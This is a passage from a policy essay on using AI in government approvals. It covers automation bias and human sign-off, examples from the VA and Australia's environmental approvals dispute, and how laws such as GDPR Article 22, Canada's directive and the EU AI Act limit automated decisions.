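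Worledge and colleagues then built an assistant that uses language models to check each requirement and quotes the passages it relies on. In their test with 66 law students, those using the assistant were 6.0% more accurate on the average requirement and 25.9% faster. The gains were largest for requirements that involved searching through many documents. Court staff have less time than the students had, so they might benefit more, or they might stop opening the quoted passages.

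In a less familiar division of labour, AI checks decisions that people have already made. In *Understanding LLMs in Title-Abstract Screening* (2026), people decided which studies belonged in a literature review, and language models then flagged possible mistakes. The models caught errors that would have excluded relevant evidence. An agency could likewise use AI for a second opinion after an official has reached a decision.

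*Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulates a different scheme for American food benefits. A risk score chooses which cases to review, AI flags possible discrepancies, and staff also carry out an ordinary review of cases with no flag. In the simulation, this cut errors more cheaply than choosing cases by risk score alone, but nobody yet knows whether AI can find the errors reliably enough. Accuracy also mattered in a randomised trial cited in *Due Process on Hold* (2026), where a chatbot helped benefits caseworkers answer factual questions when its own answers were right.

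### Is human sign-off a safeguard?

Ben Green argues in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* that governments put far too much faith in human sign-off. Of the 41 policies Green examined, some forbid decisions by software alone, some require that officials have the discretion to override the software, and some require "meaningful" human review of its output.

According to Green, people mostly can't do what these policies ask of them. London police judged matches from a live facial recognition system to be correct three times as often as they were. American judges are less deferential, but they often override risk scores to detain more people and are often harsher to Black defendants than to white defendants with the same score.

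Green's more original claim is that human oversight gives flawed tools a legitimacy they don't deserve. The Austrian employment service praised its algorithm as objective and precise, then answered critics by saying it was only a second opinion that staff would review. Front-line staff can also be blamed for a tool's mistakes. When Detroit police wrongly arrested a Black man after a false facial recognition match, the police chief, who had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time, blamed sloppy detective work. Green makes a similar criticism of a 2016 Wisconsin judgment that let courts use COMPAS in sentencing as long as judges kept their discretion.

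Green would instead require an agency to publish its reasons for using a tool, including evidence that the proposed human review works, and to win public approval before starting. This seems right, but Green's pessimism about human review needs some qualification. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi find no sign that judges rely too much on risk scores, and in Virginia the influence of such a score declined over time. Vaccaro and colleagues' results also suggest that officials often do better with AI than without it. If an agency's alternative is an unaided official, AI with imperfect human review may still be an improvement, but this is a much weaker argument for using a tool that would be unacceptable without that review.

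The VA's experience is an example of false reassurance. In December 2021 it began using software to gather evidence on veterans' claims that their high blood pressure had got worse. The software searched medical records for blood pressure readings and medication, and compiled a summary sheet for the employee deciding the claim. The VA Office of Inspector General's *Improvements Needed for VBA's Claims Automation Project* (2023) found wrong decisions in 16 of 60 sampled claims, or 27%.

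The sheets omitted some readings and drugs and misreported other readings. They also did not show whether a high reading was taken in, say, an emergency room. But the inspector general blamed the wrong decisions mainly on the project's instructions to staff, which departed from the VA's manual on how to determine a veteran's usual blood pressure and when to order a medical examination. The software therefore did not cause most of the wrong decisions, but staff failed to make up for the errors in the sheets and the instructions.

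Each sheet carried a note telling staff to check all the evidence themselves. The sheet could save them much work only if they skipped that check and risked missing something. The VA's own reviewers had reported that the sheets were 100% accurate, but a contractor later found defects in every sheet it examined. Checkers had also missed defects in the VA's automation of survivor benefits, where they used a narrow checklist.

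Human sign-off can be just as poor when no AI is involved. The employee mentioned earlier who rubber-stamped benefits worked in Philadelphia and gave final authorisation to decisions that colleagues had prepared. According to the VA Office of Inspector General's *Inadequate Oversight Allowed a Senior Benefits Representative to Inaccurately Authorize Thousands* (2025), this person authorised about 85,300 claims in three years, spending an average of 4.7 minutes on each, compared with about 21 minutes for others in the same job. Of 32 decisions the auditors sampled, 27 had at least one error, although some of the errors were only procedural.

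Managers knew about the pace, and one district director wrote in 2023 that it was physically impossible for someone doing the job properly. But the employee was contributing more than 35% of the office's target for completed claims, and local leaders defended the arrangement. Quality reviewers typically looked at three cases a month, and the employee met the quality standard every year. The small sample alone doesn't explain this, because if 84% of decisions have an error, three random ones will all be clean less than 1% of the time. The reviewers must have missed errors or used a more forgiving standard than the auditors did.

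Agencies will underestimate a machine if they compare it with their official procedure, in which every employee reads every document. The fair comparison is with what their staff do on an ordinary day.

### Why a 95% accurate aid is dangerous

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. *AI-Assisted Safety Assessment* (Stein, 2026), a presentation about nuclear regulation, distinguishes two resulting errors. In an error of omission, a reviewer misses a problem because the AI did not flag it. In an error of commission, a reviewer follows the AI's wrong advice despite evidence against it.

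Stein warns that an aid with 95% accuracy is most harmful once reviewers have learned that checking is usually a waste of time. Suppose a thorough check takes 20 minutes. A reviewer will find one error per 20 checks on average, which takes almost seven hours, and has a 36% chance of finding none in the first 20. If the aid's accuracy improves to 99%, finding an error takes about 33 hours on average. A conscientious reviewer with a backlog will start to skip checks, and for a long time nothing will seem to go wrong.

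A more accurate tool can lead to more wrong decisions if reviewers check fewer of its answers. In an invented example, reviewers check every answer from a 90% accurate tool and catch nine out of ten of its errors, so only 1% of final decisions are wrong. With a 95% accurate tool, they relax and check one answer in five. At the same catch rate, they find only 18% of its errors, and 4.1% of final decisions are wrong. An agency therefore has to measure the reviewer and the tool together.

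Expertise offers limited protection against bad AI advice. Stein cites experiments in which accurate AI advice modestly improved clinicians' diagnostic accuracy, while biased advice reduced it by about three times as much. Even when the biased advice came with explanations, accuracy was 9.1 percentage points below the baseline. In another study, a manipulated tool reduced junior doctors' accuracy at reading heart traces from 57% to 48%.

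Nuclear licensing has some natural defences, since reviews take months and several people read each file. But months of reliable output give reviewers time to form bad habits, and each reviewer may assume that someone else has checked. Spatola (2026), in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, reports experiments in which people relied more and more on systems that gave direct answers. When the systems later made mistakes, people missed even obvious ones.

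### When review works

Reviewers are most useful when they have information that the machine doesn't have. The best judges in Angelova and colleagues' study did well because they had relevant information that the score left out. Seattle's permit staff were right to waive a land survey after talking to the geotechnical team. An agency should direct reviewers to cases where they can learn more by visiting a site or calling an expert. It gains much less by asking them to second-guess a prediction using the same data as the machine.

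In Vaccaro and colleagues' 2026 analysis, people and AI together did better when they handled different parts of a task, although this doesn't prove that the division caused the improvement. For a device application, AI could check whether the test reports follow the standards they cite, while a specialist judges whether a new dosing method creates a new danger. If the specialist has the final say only on the dosing question, they can't wrongly overrule the AI on the checks it does well.

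Reviewers also need evidence they can check quickly. Worledge and colleagues designed their assistant around quotations because earlier research suggested that evidence helps people catch mistakes, whereas a fluent explanation may only persuade them. Spatola similarly says that explanations reduce over-reliance only under certain conditions, especially when using them is easier than doing the task unaided. Citations still don't guarantee accuracy, as Gordian showed when it confused safety limits with operating ranges.

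Stein recommends that reviewers form their own view before seeing the AI's. Doing this for every case would use up most of the time that AI saves, but an agency could do it for a random tenth of cases. This would keep reviewers in practice and let the agency keep comparing officials with the machine. An agency could model a larger comparison on one at the machine-learning conference ICML. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (2026) randomly assigned 1,920 willing reviewers to a conservative or a permissive policy on language models, then compared the two groups' reviews of the same papers.

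None of this will help if reviewers lack time or if refusing to sign gets them into trouble. Four minutes, as in the Los Angeles case, is too little time for even a careful attorney to review 55 pages. The Philadelphia office gave its managers a reason to value speed over accuracy. An agency could set a minimum time for difficult cases and stop using the number of completed files as the main measure of performance. It could also insert files with known errors and count how many each reviewer catches. These tests should continue as long as the tool is in use, because carelessness develops gradually.

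Agencies should also record how overrides turn out, and give more discretion to reviewers whose overrides improve results. The selective labels problem makes this hard for safety approvals. Later injuries or recalls will provide some evidence about whether a reviewer was right to approve a device that the machine would have refused, but no such evidence will appear when a reviewer blocks a device that the machine would have approved. The agency could instead give a sample of those blocked applications to a second group of experts, without telling them what the reviewer or the machine had concluded.

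## Are there approvals that no machine should make, however accurate it is?

Most of the failures described so far were errors that better software might have avoided. Some objections to delegation would remain even if an agency's machine predicted the consequences of approvals better than any official. Critics could still say that the machine would settle questions of value, that the agency would lose its claim to power, that people have a right to a human decision, and that officials would lose the skill to supervise the machine.

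### Choices that evidence can't settle

Suppose a new drug gives 1,000 patients an average of six more months of good health, but causes fatal liver failure in two of them, who each lose 20 years of life. Together the patients gain 500 years and lose 40. Two experts who accept these figures can still disagree about approving the drug because one thinks causing a death is much worse than leaving an illness untreated, and a more accurate forecast would not settle their disagreement.

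Caputo says some decisions depend on fundamental value judgments, such as how to balance drug safety against patients' access, or privacy against security. Such decisions need democratic authority, which no technical system can supply. Using AI to make them without people risks what Caputo calls "values laundering", in which a contested choice looks like a neutral calculation. This could easily happen with a model trained on past approvals, because it would apply whatever weight earlier officials gave to deaths and benefits without showing what that weight was.

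The best reply is that people can set the weights in advance and let the machine apply them. In the example, refusal is right only if a year of life lost to the drug counts more than 500/40 = 12.5 times as much as a year of health gained. An agency could publish the ratio it uses, as it could the loss ratio behind an approval threshold, and the public could dispute it. That might be more open than leaving it to experts, who also hide value judgments. Caputo notes that scientific advice to governments also has a reputation for values laundering.

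This reply answers much of the objection, but fixed weights cover only the trade-offs that someone foresaw. If both of the patients who died were pregnant, for example, the agency might want to reconsider its ratio, and people often don't know what they think about such a case until they face one. A machine could extrapolate from the published weights, but it would then be making a new value judgment.

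The objection therefore applies to particular cases rather than to whole subjects such as drugs or reactors. For the drug above, every ratio from 1 to 10 leads to approval. If nobody seriously defends a ratio outside that range, the approval hides no contested choice. If the drug gave patients only two extra months, the break-even ratio would fall to about 4, and approval would depend on whose values the agency used. People who answer to the public should decide that case, however good the machine's forecasts are.

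### What gives an agency its authority

The US Constitution gives the power to make laws to Congress, which delegates some of it to agencies. The usual justification is that modern problems are too complex and change too fast for legislators to handle without the agencies' expertise and flexibility. In *The Automated Administrative State*, Calo and Citron (2021) argue that automation undermines this justification, because an agency that neither understands its software nor exercises any discretion over the results has given up the expertise and flexibility for which it was given power.

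The main example is Arkansas, which in 2016 replaced nurses' assessments of disabled people's home care needs with an algorithm. The new system reduced an amputee's care because he had no "foot problems". In court, officials admitted that they had missed the errors the claimants found and often lacked the expertise to detect them. The people who wrote and sold the software could not or would not explain it.

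Arkansas's system was inaccurate, so it doesn't directly show what would be wrong with an accurate one, but the argument applies to both. If an agency buys a model from a company and can't explain or question its results, it is hard to see why Congress should trust the agency with the decision rather than the company.

Coglianese (2021) takes a more favourable view in *Administrative Law in the Automated State*, which builds on earlier work with David Lehr. Coglianese argues that machine learning, used responsibly, can satisfy existing principles of administrative law and might even improve expertise and accountability. Algorithms could, in Coglianese's words, be "more faithful agents of democratic institutions", because their designers have to specify an objective, whereas an official may begin to pursue private aims. This argument is more convincing for a simple risk score than for a large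 language model, whose training can produce behaviour that nobody specified.

Agency staff could also become experts in testing the machine instead of deciding cases. A food laboratory keeps its authority when it uses a mass spectrometer that its chemists couldn't build, because they can check the instrument against samples whose composition they know. No such sample exists for the judgment that a drug's benefits outweigh its risks, so the argument for this change of role is strongest for predictions that the agency can test.

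The two sides disagree less than they seem to. Calo and Citron want government agencies to adopt technology when it strengthens the agencies' expertise and flexibility.

Even so, the public might not accept the result. Abiri (2026), in *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, treats legitimacy as a widespread belief that those who hold power exercise it rightfully, and argues that good performance doesn't guarantee this belief. People also ask who set the rules, whether they can follow the reasons and whether they can challenge the outcome. Huq (2020), in *A Right to a Human Decision*, mentions that in 2018 Flint, Michigan, stopped using a highly effective machine-learning tool for finding defective water pipes. Under pressure from residents, the city went back to human decisions, which had a far lower hit rate.

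The residents' distrust doesn't prove that the tool was illegitimate, and abandoning the tool probably left some people with bad pipes for longer. But a regulator can't ignore distrust, because a correctly approved vaccine protects few children if their parents don't trust the approval.

Secrecy is a separate problem. The VA's plan for Congress didn't mention that software was granting some survivor benefits on its own. That omission would have been objectionable even if every payment had been right, because legislators can't agree to a delegation they don't know about. The legitimacy argument doesn't rule out approvals by a machine that the legislature has openly authorised and that agency staff understand well enough to defend.

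### The right to a human decision

Another objection is that respect for people requires someone to listen to them before the state decides their case. European data protection law recognises a version of this right. Huq tests four possible justifications:

- human decisions might be more accurate across the population;
- the people affected might deserve to take part and hear reasons;
- machine decisions might lack proper reasons or individual attention;
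- automation might harm society more widely.

Huq concludes that none of these supports a general right to a human decision. Huq proposes instead a right to a well-calibrated machine decision, which people could enforce in court. The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision* stresses that machines can improve, so a right to a human decision could block useful reforms. It also notes Huq's concession that machines may do worse than people at some decisions.

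Good calibration over many cases is little comfort to someone whose own case went wrong. Appealing to a person could correct the mistake, but Psyche's *What should you do when a machine's decision does you wrong?* warns that appeals can increase the total number of errors, for example when wealthy parents challenge low grades that their children deserved.

The same could happen with medical devices. Suppose a machine refuses 100 applications, 90 of them correctly, and 40 of the companies appeal. If only two of the 40 have a safe device, and human reviewers are right 90% of the time, the reviewers will on average correct 1.8 wrongful refusals but approve 3.8 unsafe devices, so total errors rise from 10 to 12. If eight of the 40 had safe devices, errors would fall to 6. Whether appeals reduce errors therefore depends largely on what share of the companies that appeal have safe devices.

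Solove and Matsumi (2024) object that decisions about people involve emotional and moral considerations that algorithms are not ready to weigh and may never be. They also argue that relying on quantifiable data can change the nature of the decision. For example, an official deciding a disability claim should ask whether the claimant can hold down a job. A model trained on old files may instead predict whether people with similar records usually received the benefit. Making that prediction more accurate would not establish whether this claimant can work. Coglianese supports automation but also worries that an automated state could lack human empathy.

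These concerns are serious when the state judges a person, but they carry much less weight when a pharmaceutical company applies to sell a drug, because a company can't feel humiliated. The company can fairly demand an impartial, prompt and reasoned decision, but a good machine might provide one. Huq notes that the European right, too, belongs to natural individuals.

Some safety licensing decisions involve judging a person. Letting a machine revoke a nurse's licence would raise much the same concern as letting it deny a disability claim. Allowing machines to grant approvals but not to refuse or revoke them avoids most of this difficulty.

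People affected by an approval, such as patients who want a new drug or families near a proposed reactor, may also reasonably want a say about the risks they will bear, even though the agency isn't judging them. An official's signature on each licence gives them little say. They would have more in a public hearing on how to weigh the risks, and a machine could then apply the result.

### Losing the skill to supervise

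Officials learn to judge applications by deciding them. If a machine takes over, experienced reviewers get out of practice and new ones never acquire the skill. This can happen even if the machine handles only easy cases, since trainees usually start on those. The problem remains even if the machine is accurate, because products and applicants change, and someone has to notice when it no longer is.

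Staff cuts can have the same effect, and Caputo points out that the US government is reducing its expert workforce just as it adopts AI.

But some skills can disappear without much harm, and supervising a machine takes different skills from doing its job. If errors show up quickly, as in rooftop solar, an agency can measure the error rate without having staff who can design the wiring. The loss of skill is a stronger objection for drugs, because expert judgment is one of the few checks available before any harm appears.

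An agency can keep its staff in practice by having them decide a random sample of cases, but this won't give it enough people to take over if the machine fails. Suppose an agency receives 12,000 applications a year and keeps enough reviewers for 1,200. If a fault forces it to suspend the machine for three months, about 3,000 applications will arrive and the staff will decide 300 of them. The other 2,700 applicants will press the agency to switch the machine back on, perhaps before anyone has fixed the fault. Keeping more reviewers in reserve would help but would reduce the savings that made automation attractive.

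### The price of keeping people in charge

Refusing to delegate also does harm. If officials wrongly approve 30 of every 10,000 products and a machine would wrongly approve 20, keeping the decision with officials lets through ten more unsafe products. Delay also harms people, such as patients who die while a useful drug waits for approval. If the difference became large enough, an agency would need a good reason for not using the machine.

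Cass Sunstein, an American legal scholar, also argues for algorithms on grounds of consistency. Different officials often reach different decisions on the same facts, and an algorithm can remove this variation, which Sunstein calls noise. This weakens the argument from dignity, since refusing someone's claim because of which official handled it is hardly respectful.

Consistency is only valuable if the rule is sound, though. Robodebt applied the same faulty calculation to hundreds of thousands of people. Language models can also be inconsistent. An agency could make its officials' decisions more consistent by writing clearer rules or giving difficult files to two readers.

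People can reasonably accept a somewhat higher error rate in return for a hearing before a person or for keeping expertise in government. How much higher is a political choice that should depend on the errors' consequences. The objection about values is different, because greater accuracy can't substitute for deciding what counts as acceptable harm.

### Australia's environmental approvals

A dispute in Australia brings these arguments together. The Environment Protection and Biodiversity Conservation Act 1999 requires federal approval for projects that could seriously harm threatened species or World Heritage sites. According to the Minerals Council of Australia's *Minerals Week 2026* (2026), the average decision time for resources projects rose from 2.3 years in 2019 to 3.8 years in 2025. The council, which represents mining companies, asked the government for A$13 million to fund a three-year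 AI pilot that Amazon Web Services would help deliver.

The pilot would include a coach to help applicants prepare their submissions, a quality check before they submit, a system for combining and tracking geographical data, and a tool for comparing risks. The Minerals Council says these would support human decisions.

The Biodiversity Council, an expert group founded by 11 universities, responded with a warning about a failure like Robodebt. Its *Robodebt for the environment* (2026) accepts that AI could help with simple tasks and first drafts, but argues that nobody can automate the assessment decisions. The Minerals Council hadn't proposed automating them, so the two sides are partly addressing different questions. But the Biodiversity Council also fears that officials would approve flawed results without checking them, which could happen even with a tool that only gives advice.

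The risk comparison needs the most caution. If it uses past approvals as a guide to what is acceptable, it will repeat the values behind them. The Biodiversity Council considers the last 20 years of approvals unsuitable for training AI, because the Act has failed to protect the environment. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, a law firm otherwise fairly positive about AI in planning, also says generating likely outcomes from past decisions would be "highly problematic".

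The obvious solution is to write down the weights, but Australia has only partly done so. Ashurst, another law firm, explains that under the reformed law the minister must be satisfied that a project meets national standards, produces a "net gain" and has no "unacceptable impact" on anything the Act protects. Projects that the government declares to be in the national interest are exempt from these tests. A prediction can't determine how much damage is unacceptable.

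The minister made the first four standards on August 19, 2026, and they were due to apply by December 1, according to the National EPA's *Next tranche of environment protection reforms and National Environmental Standards* (2026). The standards could have supplied the missing thresholds, but *Key nature standard fails to deliver promised safeguards* (2026), from the environmental lawyers' group Environmental Justice Australia, finds that the one for threatened species and protected places lacks the clear outcomes and thresholds that an earlier review recommended. The Biodiversity Council argues that clear rules would speed up assessments even without AI. Such rules would also make it easier to use AI safely, so both sides have a reason to want them.

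The Biodiversity Council's complaint about data challenges the assumption that the machine is accurate. About a third of Australia's threatened species have never had any monitoring, and the data on most others are patchy. Human assessors can phone an expert who has unpublished records, or distrust an old survey because a fire has since burned the area. An AI system could flag the fire or list whom to call, but it can't find a population of cockatoos that nobody has recorded. *Robodebt for the environment?* (Lindenmayer, 2026) warns that using AI to speed up approvals could entrench poor data along with flawed laws.

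The council also asks how AI would consult Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander Elders about cultural sites. This is a stronger argument for human involvement than one based on a mining company's dignity, because the Elders may know things that no database contains and have a claim to be heard by someone with the power to act.

Hugh Possingham of the Biodiversity Council says lost skill matters because only people who can complete an assessment themselves can critically review an AI's work. Possingham would spend the A$13 million on clearer rules and more assessors.

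*Approved* (Dillon, 2026), a think-tank report produced with a software company, says that officials' time on one complex application can cost A$250,000. At that rate, the A$13 million would cover about 52 applications. One mining application reportedly ran to 8,500 pages and weighed 43 kilograms. Western Australia's environmental regulator lost 20–30% of its staff and had to move compliance officers into approvals, so some expertise is disappearing for reasons other than AI.

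Dillon wants AI to be used much more but says it shouldn't replace human judgment on projects with significant impacts. The evidence in the report supports some caution. When South African researchers tested a customised language model on 20 real cases, it had a 78% success rate in identifying which legal requirements for an assessment applied, and did worse on large developments.

The Minerals Council estimates that a 12-month delay across all new mining projects would cost Australia A$51 billion in cumulative GDP. The lasting loss may be smaller, since a delayed mine can still produce its minerals later, and GDP doesn't measure the loss of a species. But the council says delays are also holding up 26,000 homes and more than 5,000 kilometres of transmission lines. Some of those lines would presumably carry renewable power, so slow approvals can harm the environment as well as the economy.

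The government has since gone further than the miners asked. Mallesons' *Australian Federal Budget 2026-27* (2026) reports A$105.9 million over four years for better environmental data and digital systems, including AI. Some of this money could answer the objection about missing data, especially if it pays for new surveys as well as software. But it won't determine how much habitat a mine may destroy. If the minister set a clear limit, software could check many projects against it, but until then a person has to decide in each case.

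## Which decisions does the law reserve for people?

Few laws explicitly require a person to decide. Most forbid fully automated decisions unless an exception applies, restrict automation to certain kinds of decision or software, or require more human involvement as the stakes rise. They mainly protect people whom a government or company is judging, so many barely apply to safety approvals.

### Prohibitions with exceptions

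Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, if the person has explicitly consented, or if EU or national law authorises the decision and provides safeguards. A public agency would normally rely on the third exception, so a European government can automate such decisions if legislation authorises them first.

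Article 22 protects only natural persons. If an AI system licensed a drug, the company would have no right under the article. The patients who later took the drug would have none either, because the decision is not about them. A pharmacist would have the right if an AI system decided their application for a professional licence.

A system can still fall under Article 22 of the GDPR when a person signs off on its output. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates the probability that someone will repay a loan. When a rejected borrower complained, SCHUFA argued that it only supplied a number and the lender made the decision. In December 2023 the Court of Justice of the EU ruled that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score led to refusal almost every time.

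The Court of Justice set no percentage for when a decision "draws strongly" on a score. An agency could estimate its own reliance by comparing officials' decisions with and without the score, as the bail trial in Wisconsin did. Judges there agreed with the score only slightly more often when they saw it, which suggests they did not rely on it strongly. An official who signs whatever the software proposes would be relying on it much more.

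The European Commission proposed rewriting Article 22 in November 2025 as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to digital law. According to a side-by-side comparison by EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, the new wording would replace the "right not to be subject" to automated decisions with a list of conditions under which they are allowed. A company could also automate a decision about a contract even if a person could have made it. In a separate position paper, EDRi (2026) objects that the new wording would abandon a prohibition with limited exceptions.

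The change would matter more to banks than to public agencies, since agencies would still need a law that authorises the automation. But courts usually read exceptions to a prohibition narrowly, and the SCHUFA judgment called Article 22 a prohibition in principle. A court might allow more automation if the article began with a permission.

EU governments have resisted part of the rewrite. EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) welcomed their early compromise, which kept the structure of Article 22. The Council of the EU's June 2026 draft, *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), does amend the article. Its recitals again describe a right not to be subject to automated decisions, but keep the looser test for contracts.

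EU governments agreed their negotiating position on October 21, 2026, two weeks after a failed attempt (Rijo, 2026, *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks*). The European Parliament, whose members have tabled more than 1,000 amendments, has not yet agreed its position. Rudl (2026), in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, reports that it should do so in February. Negotiations can begin only then, so the existing Article 22 still applies and the EU will miss its leaders' target of agreement by the end of 2026.

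The United Kingdom has already loosened its version. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, whose rules on automated decisions took effect in February 2026, an organisation no longer needs to meet one of the three exceptions to automate most significant decisions. It must tell people about the decision, let them comment on and contest it, and provide human intervention if they ask.

Stricter limits remain for decisions that use sensitive data such as health records, so a British agency can automate decisions about parking permits more easily than decisions about disability benefits. The Act counts a decision as solely automated if there was no "meaningful human involvement". This test should stop an organisation from avoiding the safeguards by just having someone click "confirm".

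### Limits on the decision or the software

Germany's general rule, section 35a of its Administrative Procedure Act, has since 2017 let an agency issue a fully automated decision only if a legal provision allows it and the agency has neither discretion nor a margin of assessment. An agency has discretion when it may choose between several lawful outcomes. It has a margin of assessment when courts will accept, within limits, its judgment on whether the facts satisfy a vague term in the law.

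Unlike Article 22, this rule also covers decisions about companies. Suppose a law requires the city to permit any garage under three metres high that stands at least a metre from the boundary. A machine could issue that permit if another provision authorised this. If the law said that the city "may" permit taller garages, a person would have to decide whether to permit them.

The rule allows more automation than it may seem to, because German courts treat most vague legal terms as having one correct application, which a judge can check. A decision can therefore require difficult judgment but formally leave the agency no margin, in which case it can be automated if a legal provision permits it. Legislators can also write separate rules for particular fields. The rule for tax offices requires officials to fully check a sufficient number of randomly selected returns. The FDA has no comparable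 published check on the import lines that PREDICT releases.

Finnish legislation that took effect in May 2023 lets an authority automate a decision only if the case needs no individual judgment or an official has already made that judgment. The software must apply rules that people wrote in advance, which excludes models trained on data. Under this law, in a case like Seattle's basement on a steep slope, an official could waive the land survey and let the software check everything else.

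A Finnish authority must also make and document a formal decision before it puts such a system into use. This requirement addresses a weakness in many automation projects, where a series of technical upgrades can produce a system that makes binding decisions but that nobody approved as a whole. If the system later fails, investigators can find out who chose to use it and why.

France's Constitutional Council ruled in June 2018 that a government agency cannot base an administrative decision about an individual case solely on an algorithm that can revise its own rules without the agency's control and validation. An agency therefore could not rely solely on a model that kept learning from each new application unless it controlled and validated the changes.

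Most of today's language models do not learn in this way, because their weights stay fixed until the developer releases a new version. An agency could probably satisfy this part of the ruling if it tested and approved each version, but probably not if the supplier could replace the model without asking. The council also required the agency to be able to explain in detail how the system processed the case, which may be harder to do with a language model.

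### Limits that rise with the stakes

Canada's 2019 Directive on Automated Decision-Making bases the required human involvement on the harm a decision could do. A federal department answers a questionnaire about its system and receives an impact level from I, for brief and reversible effects, to IV, for irreversible ones. The system may decide without a person's direct involvement at levels I and II, but a person must make the final decision at levels III and IV.

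The questionnaire covers effects on health, economic interests and the environment as well as rights, so it can identify dangers to people who are not applying for anything, such as the neighbours of a chemical plant. This makes it a better model for safety approvals than Article 22.

Its scoring has a flaw, though. Level III begins just above 50% of the maximum impact score, but a department that reports enough precautions gets a 15% reduction. A system that scores 55% can therefore drop to level II, where the final decision doesn't have to be made by a person. Testing and consultation may justify some reduction, but they don't change whether a harm can be reversed. The department also fills in the questionnaire itself.

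The EU's AI Act requires human oversight of "high-risk" AI systems. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, disregard its output and stop it, but the Act does not generally require them to decide each case. The high-risk list includes systems that assess eligibility for public benefits or examine visa applications. It does not include drug licensing or the approval of building plans as such, so the oversight requirement might not apply to an AI system that approved medicines, even though it would apply to one that assessed housing benefit.

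The duty will also take effect later than planned. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines introduces new rules* reports that an amending regulation took effect on July 27, 2026. The obligations now start on December 2, 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and on August 2, 2028 for those built into products, according to Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved*. The original date for most stand-alone systems was August 2026. The delay is meant to give companies time to obtain the technical standards they need. Until the obligations start, a benefits agency can use a system that the Act classes as high-risk without meeting them, although the GDPR still applies.

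US federal agencies follow M-25-21, a memorandum that the White House budget office issued in April 2025. It treats AI as high-impact if its output is a principal basis for a decision with legal, binding or otherwise significant effects on people's rights or safety. An AI system that licensed reactors would qualify. The agency would have to test the system before using it, assess its impact, monitor it, train its operators and provide suitable human oversight. An agency's chief AI officer can waive these requirements in particular cases.

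The memorandum does not reserve any approval for a person, and a later administration could replace it without asking Congress. It also covers only AI. The FDA has said that PREDICT, which releases millions of shipments, uses no AI, so the memorandum may not apply to it. A statute would be harder to change but might not be more binding. The VA's lawyers, for example, read the word "should" in the PACT Act as aspirational.

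### Is the software a delegate or a tool?

An older rule in American law limits who may exercise an agency's power. In *United States Telecom Association v. FCC* (2004), a federal appeals court considered the Federal Communications Commission's (FCC) decision to let state regulators determine where telephone companies had to share their networks. The court held that an agency may normally delegate decisions to its own staff, but not to outsiders unless Congress has allowed it. It was concerned that outsiders might pursue their own goals and make it less clear who was accountable. Outsiders may still gather facts and give advice.

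Whether this rule applies to software depends on how one describes it. An agency that uses a thermometer has not delegated anything to it. Coglianese and Lehr argued in 2017 that machine learning resembles a thermometer in this respect, because it has no interests of its own and people choose what it should predict. PREDICT fits this description well, since people at the FDA control its rules and thresholds.

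A language model from a private company is harder to call a tool. The company decides what the model learns from and how cautious it is, and a new version may weigh the same evidence differently. The FDA has already replaced the model behind its assistant, Elsa, with one from another supplier. If Elsa had been approving devices, the standard for approval could have changed with the switch, without any official deciding to change it. An outside company would then have had much the same influence that worried the court in 2004. The argument for calling the model a tool is stronger if the agency sets the loss ratio, tests each version and decides when to adopt it.

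More recent judgments suggest that the agency must keep the final say but need not use it often. In *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), the Supreme Court upheld a scheme in which a private company calculates figures that determine a charge on telephone companies. The Court reasoned that the company only assists the FCC, which keeps the authority to decide. Under the FCC's rules, the figures take effect if the commission does nothing for 14 days, so fairly passive supervision can be enough. An AI system whose approvals took effect unless an official objected would look rather similar, although approving a new drug requires much more judgment than projecting a budget.

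The Constitution also requires that a senior official be able to review some final decisions. In *United States v. Arthrex* (2021), the Supreme Court objected that administrative patent judges' final decisions lacked this review, and it gave the head of the patent office the power to review them. The case concerned human officials, but an agency presumably could not avoid the requirement by replacing them with software.

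Other countries have laws that expressly allow computers to make some official decisions. Britain's Social Security Act 1998 allows a computer to make a benefit decision if an officer is responsible for its operation. Australian statutes often treat a computer's decision as one made by the head of the department. The Office of the Australian Information Commissioner (OAIC) found 64 statutes with provisions on automated decisions, the earliest of which date from about 2001.

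The 2018 Australian case *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* shows why such provisions are useful. The tax office sent a taxpayer a computer-generated letter that seemed to waive the interest on a debt. Two of the three judges held that the letter was not a decision, because no official had gone through the mental process of making one. On that reasoning, an automated approval without a statutory basis might not count as an approval, and a company that relied on it could have been selling a product without a licence.

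Statutory authority can also be too broad. The provision in Australia's Therapeutic Goods Act, under which the government approves medicines, is worded generally and does not confine computer decisions to simple products. Agencies may also not disclose that they use their authority. In October 2025 the OAIC searched the websites of the 23 agencies that these statutes authorise. Only four disclosed in their official publications that they automate decisions. Outside evidence suggested that two others also do so, and some of the rest may not use the power. None had published a policy on automating decisions.

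A 2022 California law requires most of the state's cities and counties to offer homes instant permits for rooftop solar through a platform such as SolarAPP+. The legislature thus authorised software to grant a particular safety approval, for a type of product whose requirements were already in writing.

### Machines that may only say yes

Several governments distinguish between favourable and unfavourable decisions. The distinction dates back at least to the EU's 1995 data protection directive, which the GDPR later replaced. The directive allowed an automated decision about a contract if the person got what they had asked for, and otherwise required safeguards.

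Canada's immigration department applies a similar rule to visitor visas. In 2018 it began using a model trained on past decisions to sort online applications from China and India, and later extended the approach to other countries. If an application looks routine, the software can find the traveller eligible, which mainly means they are likely to leave Canada when the visa expires. It sends all other applications to an officer and cannot refuse an application or recommend refusal. An officer still checks whether routine applicants have a criminal record or pose a security risk.

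If the model does not classify an applicant as routine, the applicant waits longer but is not refused a visa for that reason. The delay can still be unfair. If past officers were too suspicious of young applicants from a certain region, the model may rarely fast-track them, and they will wait longer than equally suitable applicants from elsewhere.

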